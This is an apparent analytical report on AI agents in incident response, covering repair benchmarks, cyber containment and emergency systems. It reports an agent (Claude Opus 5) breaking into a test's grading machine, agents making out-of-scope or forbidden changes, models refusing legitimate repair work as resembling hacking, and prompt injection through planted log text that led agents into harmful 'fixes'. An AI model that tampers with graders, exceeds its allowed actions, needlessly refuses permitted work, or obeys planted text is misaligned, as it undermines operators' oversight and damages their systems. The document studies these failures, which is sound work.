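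For example, if a service cannot look up another service's address, restarting it does not fix the lookup. A bad traffic rule needs a rollback, not a restart. The researchers tried a fixed table that matched each type of fault with an action, and gave it the correct diagnosis every time. Its actions were valid in 59.9% of incidents, about the same as the best model's after a correct diagnosis. The models also had all the logs and measurements, but these helped them little in choosing an action.

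Qi and colleagues may have counted some useful actions as invalid, because they judged each one against a prepared list. When they tried the 146 valid actions chosen by Qwen, one of the models, on the running shop, all of them restored the service. That shows that the listed actions work, but other actions might have worked too. The models also had only one try. An agent on a live system would see that its restart had changed nothing and could try again. This would take a few more minutes, or much longer if the first action had done damage.

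These results don't show that diagnosis is solved, because the shop is small and the test covered only eight types of fault. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested diagnosis alone on recorded incidents, with a penalty for naming extra causes, and the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. Longer investigations did not reliably help there either. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored about 46%.

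### Acting on the wrong thing

An alert or a hurried message from a colleague may leave it unclear exactly what to change. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do with vague instructions. They took 69 routine operations, such as restarting a service, rolling back a release or silencing an alert, and worded each one in 32 ways. Some versions named the exact target, while others used a phrase like "the old one" that could refer to several things. The agents worked without asking permission for each command, and software recorded everything they changed.

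Agents changed the wrong thing or did more than they should have in 27% to 46% of runs, depending on the agent. The paper's abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8%, which covers only runs in which the agent acted. Naming the target made the largest difference. When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of runs if the instruction identified the target exactly, compared with 9% if the description was among the vaguest.

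The agents were hardly more careful when a mistake would be more serious. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the effects were contained and in 64.0% when the instruction involved a shared or live system. A sensible engineer told to delete "the old one" from production would ask which one. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked a question in 44.5% of all runs, but DeepSeek-v4 did so in only 1.7%.

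Incident response involves the kinds of operation on which the agents did worst. They went beyond the intended scope in 60% of runs that involved deployments and traffic, and in 77% of those that involved infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The rate was no higher than 38% for any other kind. Ji and colleagues attribute the higher rates to shared controls, through which a change meant for one service can affect many.

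Their results probably overstate the problem for today's best agents, since four of the five combinations they tested used a small model. Much of the environment was also simulated, and each task had only one answer that counted as safe. But the larger models in *Incident-Arena* also made forbidden changes, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran on a large model.

### How people compare

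None of these tests includes human results, so it is hard to know whether 64% is good. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares human administrators with automated systems on 106 scenarios, built on live PostgreSQL databases with active users. A repair counted as safe only if it met the scenario's safety constraints. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

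Across all eight automated systems, 32.7% of attempts produced a correct diagnosis, 19.6% a repair and 12.4% a safe repair, so more than a third of the successful repairs were unsafe. The safe repair rate was 19.6% on easy scenarios and 7.6% on hard ones. Two of the systems were specialised database agents built on GPT-5.5. Newer models would probably do better, but a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for the models' age alone to explain.

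The gap may be smaller for other kinds of system, and the comparison leaves out the agents' main advantage, their ability to start immediately. A person who repairs 93% of faults after 40 minutes and an agent that repairs 18% after five could still work well together if the agent's failures did no harm, but the unsafe repairs give reason to doubt that.

The tests differ too much for a ranking of their scores:

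| Test | Task | Best automated result | Side effects | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Incident-Arena* | One to three faults, one hour | 64.3% repaired | Must pass | None |
| Clark and colleagues | One incident, half an hour | 78.5% mitigated | Not checked | None |
| Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults | 2.4% repaired, by a script | Measured separately | None |
| Chen and colleagues | One database scenario | 17.9% safely repaired | Must pass | 93.4% |
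| Qi and colleagues | Choose one action from records | 60.3% valid | Not checked | None |
| Ji and colleagues | Routine operation, often vaguely worded | 36.8% done safely | Must pass | None |

### What the tests leave out

Test designers choose faults that they know how to repair. Tian and colleagues, for example, accept a fault only after confirming that the system can recover from it. This makes grading fair but excludes incidents like the collapse of AWS's server manager, where nobody knew at first what would work. Many of the test applications are also public, so their code may have been in a model's training data. *DiagDBench* (2026), a database test from November, is closer to real incidents because it reproduces some faults from companies' diagnosis records. It also provides 6,940 practice cases for training agents, so high scores on its 454 test cases may partly reflect practice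 on similar faults. Such practice is more useful for routine incidents than for new ones.

Tests rarely include false alarms. *Incident-Arena* compares 13 tests, including itself, and finds only one that properly includes healthy systems that the agent should leave unchanged. That one uses recorded data, so the agent cannot break anything. In most of the others, an agent that always acts would not lose points for it, but in production it would sometimes disrupt a working service.

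The tests also measure the frequency of failures much better than their severity. In *Incident-Arena*, setting a limit slightly too high and destroying protected data each count as one failed trial. To estimate the damage from a wrong action, an organisation would have to look at the individual failures.

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test, where nothing real is at stake, so *Incident-Arena* removed clues that would reveal this from its instructions. An early version of its tasks left out information about how to submit the work, and Claude Opus 5 broke into the grading machine and ran its own code there. The test was flawed, but an agent that attacks the grader when it cannot finish a task might also tamper with a company's monitoring when it cannot clear an alarm.

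Large organisations are harder to imitate than their software. The agents in these tests have no colleagues changing the same system, no customers to prioritise and no commander with a different plan. Some of these omissions make the tests too easy, but the agents also lack help they would have at work, such as the playbooks and expert examples that Amazon's and Google's agents use. Like a new engineer, an agent that starts with only a short description might do considerably better with that material. It would help to have a few experienced engineers attempt *Incident-Arena*'s 20 tasks with the same permissions and one-hour limit.

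## Should AI agents act alone against a cyberattack?

Unlike in the repair tests, an agent responding to a cyberattack faces an attacker who is trying to stop it and may be running AI agents too. This leaves defenders less time to consult a person and gives the attacker a reason to trick any system that responds automatically.

### How much time defenders have

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combine cheap AI models with agent software written for authorised security testing. The software searches exhaustively, adjusts at once when an attempt fails, and costs little to run.

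The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning from 5 December, lists government and law enforcement among the targets. ("Super intelligence" is the term a presidential order tells US agencies to use for AI, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).) Both agencies single out a tool called Artex. According to an earlier FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), some intruders using Artex went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers went through a backup service to try to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers.

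Three hours is enough for a person to respond, if an alarm sounds early. There is less time once the intruder is inside. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to a second. It reports that criminal intruders averaged 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest in 2025 took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automatic defences and counts only intrusions it observed, so these averages may not hold for everyone. If they are roughly right, a person who needs 40 minutes, as in the earlier break-even example, would have responded in time to the average intrusion in 2024 but not in 2025.

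The NCSC also says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly every attack it has seen. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools are easy to detect because they are noisy. Organisations should therefore fix basic weaknesses, such as an old password left in a public file, before buying an agent to catch attackers who exploit them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) gives similar advice but includes more automation among the basics, because defenders now have less warning.

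Good practice does not help much once an intruder is inside, and attackers may not stay this easy to detect. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

### Why the FBI and the NCSC sound opposed

The FBI recommends that core containment actions, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, run automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that AI agents are not ready for defenders to rely on, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his two reasons. First, it is clear whether an attacker's agent has broken in, but often unclear whether a defender's agent has succeeded.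 Second, a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a bad defensive action can take down the system it was supposed to protect.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. The FBI is asking for actions that an organisation has chosen in advance, and some of these, such as revoking a password, need only an ordinary script, not AI. Chismon objects to letting an agent judge what a live network needs. He recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarising reports for analysts. The NCSC's framework grades automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. In separate guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes the tasks agents can automate as repetitive, well-defined and low-risk.

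The NCSC does not expect this to last. Computer Weekly reports that the agency is developing a national system called Cyber Shield, in which "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, possibly without needing a person. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists the system's requirements, the first of which is AI reliable and explainable enough for production. Chismon says that making autonomous defence safe enough is an unsolved problem.

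### A ladder of containment actions

Containment actions differ enormously in what they cost when the alarm is false.

| Action | What it stops | Harm if the alarm is false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Traffic from one place | Cuts off a customer or supplier | Delete the rule |
| End a session | One current sign-in | Somebody signs in again | Nothing to undo |
| Disable an account | All use of one identity | A person, or a program, cannot work | Re-enable it and rerun failed jobs |
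| Isolate a computer | Spread to and from one machine | Everyone who depends on it loses it | Reconnect it after checks |
| Shut down a network | Nearly all spread inside it | The whole site stops | Restart systems in order, over hours or months |

Blocking an address usually causes little disruption, but it can cut off a harmless service. The FBI published about a hundred addresses linked to recent attacks and advised organisations to investigate them before blocking any, because cloud companies may have since reassigned them. Blocking also brings little benefit, since an attacker can often switch to another address. Ending a session is arguably even less disruptive, but it achieves little against someone who has the password unless the agent also forces a password change.

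The harm from disabling an account depends on who or what uses it. An employee locked out at night may not notice until morning. But the FBI warns that attackers are increasingly hijacking accounts that belong to software, and disabling one of those could stop a company's payroll or backups. Likewise, isolating one person's laptop does less harm than isolating a server, which may affect thousands of people.

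Ireland's public health service, the HSE, missed chances to take less disruptive action before it shut down all its IT systems in 2021. On 14 May, criminals set off ransomware, software that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. The HSE switched off its systems to stop the spread, hospitals went back to pen and paper, and recovery took about four months. PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), found that the attackers had been inside since 18 March. Antivirus software on the first infected computer was set to record threats but not block them. The day before the attack, the HSE's security supplier warned of unhandled threats on at least 16 computers.

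Isolating one computer in March might have made the shutdown unnecessary. This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because the important warnings were mixed with unimportant ones. Still, the case supports allowing software to act early, in ways that cause little disruption, because if it waits for certainty, the only effective action left may be the most disruptive one.

### A false alarm at a hospital

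False alarms have also disrupted hospitals. On 21 April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software wrongly identified a core Windows file as a virus and removed it, crashing computers around the world. The Associated Press reported that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

Suppose that at 2 AM an agent notices a software account copying thousands of patients' scans to an unfamiliar machine. It could be a thief preparing to demand a ransom, or the radiology department moving its archive while nobody needs the bandwidth, without having told the security team.

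Suppose that a real attack would cost $2 million (L) if nobody acted before a person arrived. Each action avoids a share s of that loss but costs C in disruption, whether or not the attack is real. If q is the probability that it is real, then

**expected benefit = q·s·L − C**

With q at 20%, the options compare as follows:

| Action | Share of loss avoided (s) | Disruption (C) | Expected benefit |
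|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the copying and end the session | 50% | $5,000 | $195,000 |
| Isolate the image server | 75% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Shut down the hospital's network | 95% | $3 million | −$2.62 million |

Pausing the copying is better than isolating the server, which is better than doing nothing. Isolation costs $195,000 more than pausing and, if the attack is real, avoids another quarter of the loss, or $500,000. It becomes the best choice only when the probability of an attack exceeds 39%. An agent that compared isolation only with doing nothing would isolate the server whenever the probability exceeded about 13%.

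Shutting down the network is never worthwhile in this example. If the attack threatened every system in the hospital, so that L was $20 million, shutting down would be better than isolation once the agent was more than 70% sure. But a mistaken shutdown would cost $3 million, and an agent probably couldn't know its own certainty that precisely.

Dollar figures also leave out harm to patients. If an agent isolates the server when doctors need to open a stroke patient's scan, reconnecting it ten minutes later does not undo the delay in treatment. The hospital can reduce this danger by keeping copies of recent scans in the emergency department. It could then allow an agent to isolate the server on weaker evidence.

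### How often the alarm is false

The probability that an alarm is real is often far below 20%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why. Suppose that an organisation sees 10,000 innocent sign-ins for each one by an intruder, and that a detector catches 99% of intruders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent users. The detector then raises about 100 false alarms for each real one, so each alarm has only a 1% chance of being real. In the hospital example, a 1% chance would justify only pausing the copying.

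In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed staff in security operations centres, who similarly described most of their alarms as false. Many of those alarms had correctly detected unusual behaviour that had a legitimate explanation, like the radiology department's move. The 99% in the title is an analyst's impression, however, and the share varies between organisations.

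If a second check is as good as the first detector and makes independent mistakes, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 50% when it passes both, which is enough to justify isolating the server. Much of an AI agent's value could come from running such checks. In the minutes after the alarm, while somebody phones the radiologist, it can compare the copying with maintenance calendars, past transfers and the account's usual behaviour.

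There is little public field data on how often automatic containment wrongly affects legitimate users and devices. Microsoft's Defender can already isolate devices and disable accounts without human approval. Microsoft says it does so only on high-confidence signals, but that doesn't show how many employees Defender has wrongly locked out, or for how long. An organisation can gather its own figures by having the software record what it would have done for a few months. Somebody has to read that record, because software in a recording mode, as the HSE's antivirus software was, doesn't block attacks itself.

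### What an attacker can do with an automatic defence

Cyberattacks differ from emergencies such as power cuts because an attacker may study how defenders respond. If an agent reliably isolates a server after a certain kind of alarm, an attacker who cannot break into the server may still be able to take it offline by triggering that alarm. In the hospital example, ten provoked pauses would cost $50,000 and ten provoked isolations would cost $2 million, even if the attacker encrypted nothing.

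The probability q therefore depends on the attacker's behaviour as well as the detector. An organisation might find over a quiet year that 60% of an alarm's warnings are real, and then face an attacker who sets it off deliberately. Actions that do little harm if the alarm is false limit what the attacker can gain this way, which is a reason to prefer them even when a stronger action appears to have a slightly higher expected benefit.

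Attackers can also plant text for the agent to read. The FBI warns that hidden instructions in emails, invoices or customers' messages can trick an organisation's AI tools into unauthorised actions. An agent that investigates an attack is especially vulnerable to this, because much of its evidence is text the attacker wrote. For example, the FBI reports that some attackers' programs identify themselves to websites with words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". A careless analyst, human or AI, might mistake these labels for proof of a planned test.

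Pasquini and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether planted text could mislead agents that repair software. They triggered errors in two demonstration applications that put text of their choosing in the logs. The agents then carried out a harmful "fix" in roughly nine out of ten attempts. The researchers also stopped their attack with a filter that removes untrusted text before the agent reads it. Attackers who know about such a filter may find ways around it, and newer models may be harder to fool, but the result is a reason not to treat logs as neutral evidence.

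The FBI recommends requiring a person's approval before any AI tool that reads untrusted outside material can change records or settings. Applied strictly, this would stop an incident agent from disabling an account without approval, even though the FBI also wants containment to be automatic. One way to satisfy both recommendations is to have the agent investigate while a simple rule carries out containment based on signals that are hard to forge, such as the sign-in system's record that one account has tried 500 passwords.

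It is also hard to know when an attack is over. A second check after a delay, like the one Google's incident agent makes, can catch a failed repair, but an intruder can wait longer than the delay. If an agent disables one stolen account and the alarms stop, the intruder may have left or may be quietly using another account. An agent can therefore contain an attack on its own but should not close the case without human approval.

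### How well agents investigate, plan and patch

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a test by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, measures how well agents investigate cyberattacks. The researchers simulated eight attacks on an invented company and gave agents the security logs. The agents had to search the logs to answer questions such as which account an intruder had used, and they received partial credit for intermediate findings. The models in the original study averaged 25% of the available credit, and the best earned 37%. Microsoft later reported 56% for GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

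Current models would probably do even better. But an agent that misses a large part of an attack is likely to leave the intruder a way back in. It can still be useful for the mildest responses, such as ending a suspicious session, which doesn't require knowing how the intruder got in.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) worked on the next step, choosing a response. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, they trained a small model on example incidents and gave it access to current threat information. At each stage of the response, the model proposes several actions, predicts the consequences of each, and picks the one with the shortest expected recovery time. This cut recovery times by up to 22% compared with leading general models. The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, considering more options can make the probability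 of choosing a useless action as small as desired.

This is a better way to plan than accepting a model's first idea, but it was tested on logs of past incidents, where a bad action damages nothing and no attacker reacts. The proof also assumes the model's predictions are reasonably accurate, and misleading evidence could make them wrong.

AI has had its clearest success in finding and patching software flaws. In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team's system searched widely used open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. Together the systems found 54 different flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

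In this competition, software could check the patches, because each one had to fix the flaw without breaking the program's tests. An agent containing an attack rarely gets such a clear result, as Chismon points out. Patching also does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so it is better suited to the hours and days before an attack, when somebody can still test the patch before it goes live.

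### The defence that crashed 8.5 million computers

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a routine update with new descriptions of suspicious behaviour to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. According to the company's root cause analysis, published that August, one part of Falcon was designed to receive 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. This update was the first to use the twenty-first, and Windows computers crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing value. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program had let the update through.

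CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing it did not repair them, because Falcon starts with Windows and many machines crashed again at each restart before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start those machines in a special mode and delete a file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

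*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) used external scans of hospitals' internet services and found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals it could measure. The scans show that services went down at the time of the outage, but not that Falcon caused each failure. CrowdStrike disputed the findings.

This mistake is relevant to AI agents because of how CrowdStrike deployed Falcon, although no AI agent made it and it was not a false alarm. Falcon had deep access to each computer, and CrowdStrike sent such updates to everyone at once, even to customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the program. A security agent that runs on one company's model in thousands of organisations could fail in the same way. If it mistakes a harmless Windows update for an attack, it may isolate computers in all of those organisations within minutes.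 The damage would then be far more widespread than any one customer had considered when switching the agent on.

CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. Customers who receive an update last remain exposed to a new attack for longer. That delay seems justified for anything that could stop a computer from starting, but less justified for something as mild as a list of addresses to watch.

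### When the agent refuses to help

An agent can also fail by refusing to do the work. Investigating an attack may involve examining malicious code or checking whether a stolen password still works, and both look like things an attacker would do. AI companies train their models to refuse such requests or add filters that block them, and these safeguards sometimes stop defenders too.

In *Incident-Arena*, which tests agents on ordinary software faults, models also occasionally refused to repair a system because the work resembled hacking. Asking again usually solved the problem, and the researchers counted a trial as failed after three unsuccessful retries. They do not report how often this happened. Refusals may well be more common in security work, which more closely resembles an attack.

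The AI companies have reason to be careful, because a model that helped anyone who claimed to be a defender would help many attackers. Attackers also describe their work as authorised, and Artex began as a tool for security testing. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, usually by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials.

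AI companies can reduce the problem by checking who their customers are. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals fuller use of its models. An organisation should apply for such access well before it needs it. It should also rehearse its incident tasks with the exact model it plans to use, since a new version may refuse a task that the old one carried out. A second model from another company is a sensible backup.

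The timing of a refusal also matters. If the agent refuses at the start, the organisation loses a minute or two and calls a person. If it refuses halfway, it may have disabled an employee's account but left the intruder's session open, and the person who takes over needs to know exactly which steps it has completed. A script that revokes passwords and ends sessions would not refuse, which is another reason to use scripts rather than the model for the most urgent containment actions.

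## Can AI agents be trusted in natural disasters and other physical emergencies?

A defender can contain many cyberattacks with a few commands, but after an earthquake or a flood people need ambulances, crews and supplies. AI is now used in several ways in such emergencies, mostly in the form of narrow prediction systems, which turn data into one kind of estimate, such as a rainfall map or a risk score. Agents built on language models are used much less.

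| Task | Recent example | Kind of system | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | The European weather centre's AI model, in regular service since February 2025 | Prediction | Informs |
| Warning the public | Google's earthquake alerts on Android phones | Detection and prediction | Acts |
| Sorting emergency calls | New Orleans, for calls made near a known car crash | Conversational AI | Acts within narrow limits |
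| Assessing damage | Microsoft's analysis of satellite images of Mandalay after Myanmar's earthquake of March 2025 | Image recognition | Informs |
| Allocating crews and supplies | Swedish trial of ambulance priorities, published in 2026 | Prediction | Recommends |
| Operating trains | San Francisco's BART trains, which slow down after an earthquake alert | Fixed rule | Acts |
| Operating dams and power grids | The California grid operator's 2025 plan to pilot software that analyses outage reports | Language model | Informs |

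When AI only provides information, people can still check it. Microsoft, for example, treated its map of damaged buildings in Mandalay as a first guide for people on the ground. Dam operators generally use forecasts to plan water releases but make the decisions themselves. Power grids do have automation that acts within a fraction of a second, but the relays that disconnect a faulty line follow fixed rules.

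Software warns the public, slows trains and answers a few emergency calls on its own. A mistaken action in these tasks usually does little harm, or a person can take over quickly.

### Seconds before the shaking

Earthquake warnings must go out too quickly for a person to review the evidence and approve them. An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. The P-wave travels at roughly 6 km a second and does little damage, while the S-wave follows at about 3.5 km a second and shakes the ground much harder. In a town 100 km away, the P-wave arrives after about 17 seconds and the S-wave after about 29. A warning sent 10 seconds after the earthquake began would therefore give the town about 19 seconds to prepare.

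Google's earthquake alert system uses phones as sensors. Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, explains that a phone lying still can detect the P-wave with the same sensor that rotates its screen. The phone then sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which combines the signals from many phones to estimate where the earthquake is and how large it is. The system sends a "BeAware" notification for light shaking. For stronger shaking, it sends a "TakeAction" alert, which takes over the screen and plays a loud sound.

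Analysing an earthquake for longer improves the estimate but shortens the warning. In a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Türkiye in April 2025, the first alert went out after 8 seconds, by which time an S-wave would have travelled about 28 km. Each further second of analysis would have added about 3.5 km to the zone that got no warning.

Automatic warnings are best suited to cheap responses. Suppose that slowing a city's trains costs $10,000 in delays and, if the shaking is strong, avoids $5 million of harm on average. Slowing them is then worthwhile whenever the chance of strong shaking is above 0.2%. Suppose also that shutting off the city's gas costs $20 million, because crews have to check and relight the gas in every home, and avoids $100 million of fire damage if the shaking is strong. Shutting it off is worthwhile only if the chance of strong shaking is above 20%. The system could slow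 the trains on its first rough estimate and wait a few seconds for a better one before deciding whether to shut off the gas.

Taking cover under a table is even less disruptive than slowing a train, and people seem to forgive unnecessary warnings. In Google's survey, 79% of people who received an alert but felt no shaking still called it very helpful, though people who answered the survey may have liked the alerts more than those who didn't.

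### The missing warnings in Türkiye

At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Türkiye. Google's system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Each whole step on the magnitude scale represents about 32 times as much energy, so the system underestimated the energy by a factor of more than 20,000.

The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google's alert system sent only 469 TakeAction alerts, although ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning. About half a million people got the milder notification, which does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting and so would have woken few of them. The system also underestimated a second large earthquake later that day, sending 8,158 TakeAction alerts and just under four million milder ones.

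The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. Nobody can say how many a warning would have saved, since many were asleep in buildings that collapsed, and 35 seconds is rarely enough to escape from an upper floor.

Google's researchers blamed limitations in the detection algorithms. They revised the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again, which produced 10 million TakeAction alerts and 67 million milder ones. This suggests that the phones had supplied enough data and the software had processed it incorrectly. The rerun is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in the next large earthquake, because the researchers had already studied this one before revising the algorithm. A fairer test would use large earthquakes not used in the revision and count the false alarms that a more sensitive algorithm raises.

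Average accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Stogaitis reports that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years, and that the one in Türkiye was the largest. But an error of three points on one earthquake in about 11,000 has almost no effect on the median.

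### A false alarm in Nevada

ShakeAlert, the warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs on the West Coast, made the opposite mistake on 4 December 2025. It reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The alert reached phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away, as Fang (2025) reports in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada were a false alarm*. The agency cancelled the alert several minutes later.

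USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of a single communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, much as ice corrupted several sensors' readings at once on Air France Flight 447. A fourth had broken, and a fifth had picked up city noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were too weak.

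A year earlier, the same system had performed well during a real earthquake in the area. According to ShakeAlert's record for 9 December 2024, it issued its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, with a correct magnitude estimate of 5.7.

The false alarm interrupted many people's mornings, but the underestimate in Türkiye left millions without a warning that some of them badly needed. This difference justifies a low alert threshold, though not the lowest possible, because people who get too many false alarms may turn the alerts off.

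Neither mistake involved a language model. An agent that needs several seconds to read and reason would be a poor choice for sending the alert, but it could be more useful between earthquakes. An agent that checked the network all day might have noticed that three stations shared a faulty link and asked an engineer to exclude them.

### AI on the emergency line

Emergency call centres in the US have begun to use conversational AI, mostly for calls that are not emergencies. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that an AI call taker in Lake County, Indiana, has handled more than 35,000 non-emergency calls within months. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 professionals surveyed wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription and translation.

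AI also monitors calls that people answer. CISA (2025), the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, describes software in Hamilton County, Tennessee, that detects keywords in a call and alerts a supervisor, who can then listen in.

New Orleans has gone further and lets AI answer some 911 calls first. Every rush hour, hundreds of people reported the same crash, and a caller with a heart attack had to wait behind them. The AI now asks people calling from within 200 metres of a known crash whether they are reporting it. If they are, it tells them help is on the way; otherwise, it connects them to a person. Karl Fasold, director of the city's 911 agency, estimates in Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* that this saves at least two hours of call takers' time a day. The agency is about 40% short of full staffing.

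Fasold adds in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that the AI is also limited to answering when every call taker is busy. Those callers would otherwise wait in a queue, which makes the AI easier to justify. Any call that does not fit the rule goes to a person by default.

On 1 January 2025, a man drove a truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. Despite the rule, the AI answered the first two calls before passing them to a person, and for about 20 seconds the agency's records showed a hit-and-run crash. A human call taker might have made the same mistake, since the first callers had seen a vehicle hit people. Government Technology does not report that the error delayed anyone. Still, the case shows that it is hard to reserve an agent for routine calls, because nobody knows whether a call is routine until someone has answered it.

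### Who gets the first ambulance

Dispatchers may have more patients than ambulances. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in two Swedish regions that tested whether a prediction system could help them choose which patient to send an ambulance to. The trial covered 1,245 situations in which one ambulance had become free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. In about half of them, the dispatcher saw which patient the system rated at highest risk, then talked to the nurses and decided. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the patient who got the ambulance turned out to have the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst.

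Dispatchers were right in 68.3% of situations with the system and 62.5% without it, an improvement of about one correct decision in every 17 situations. A random choice would have been right in 55.7%. The improvement is barely statistically significant, and the researchers warn that a different random seed in their handling of missing data could change whether it reaches significance.

Dispatchers followed the system 81% of the time. The researchers estimate that 72.2% of the decisions would have been correct if dispatchers had always followed it. This is some evidence that giving a person the final say made the decisions slightly worse. However, the trial left out urgent patients and cases where distance or conditions at the scene mattered, which is where a dispatcher's wider knowledge is most useful.

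More accurate software does not always improve the response. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found only one other randomised trial, which tested software that listens for signs of cardiac arrest. The software detected 85.0% of cases, compared with 77.5% for usual dispatch. But only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, and dispatchers who received them did not recognise significantly more cases or recognise them faster.

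### What language models do with a possible emergency

Language models have a shorter record in this work than prediction systems. In one study in the review, GPT-4o Mini compared ambulance requests and agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time on which was most urgent. Agreement rose to 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous, so many of the disagreements were over cases that also divided the paramedics.

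*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models' triage decisions with those that physicians at a Greek hospital had made for 39,375 patients. The best models chose the same urgency level as the physicians in 61.7% of cases. The study treated the physicians' decisions as correct, so it could not identify cases where a model was right and a physician was wrong. The models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported that ChatGPT-5.5 rated 8% of high-risk breathing problems as less urgent than they were, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

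A model can make such errors because it misjudges how ill the patient is, or because it gives too little weight to missing an emergency. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separate the two. Suppose that a missed emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, and p is the probability that the patient needs emergency care. Sending the patient is then the better choice when p·R > 1 − p, or

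**p > 1 / (1 + R)**

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 17% if a missed emergency is five times as bad as a false alarm, and 9% if it is ten times as bad. The researchers asked each model separately for its probability estimate and its recommendation, then worked out which value of R best explained the model's choices.

They applied this to an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. It had caught only about 48% of 64 clear emergencies and had sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Other models caught between 94% and 100% of the emergencies, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. All of the models, including the one reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, were good at ranking patients by how likely they were to need emergency care. When the researchers told that model to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary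 referral, it caught about 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.

An unsuitable value of R explains only part of the failure, because the service caught fewer emergencies than its model's own probabilities would have allowed. The researchers also could not reproduce the service exactly. But the implied values of R differed widely between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model, so a hospital that switches models could change its priorities without knowing it. Instructions do not always fix this. Claude models shifted in the right direction but by less than the researchers asked, and small models with reasoning turned off hardly changed.

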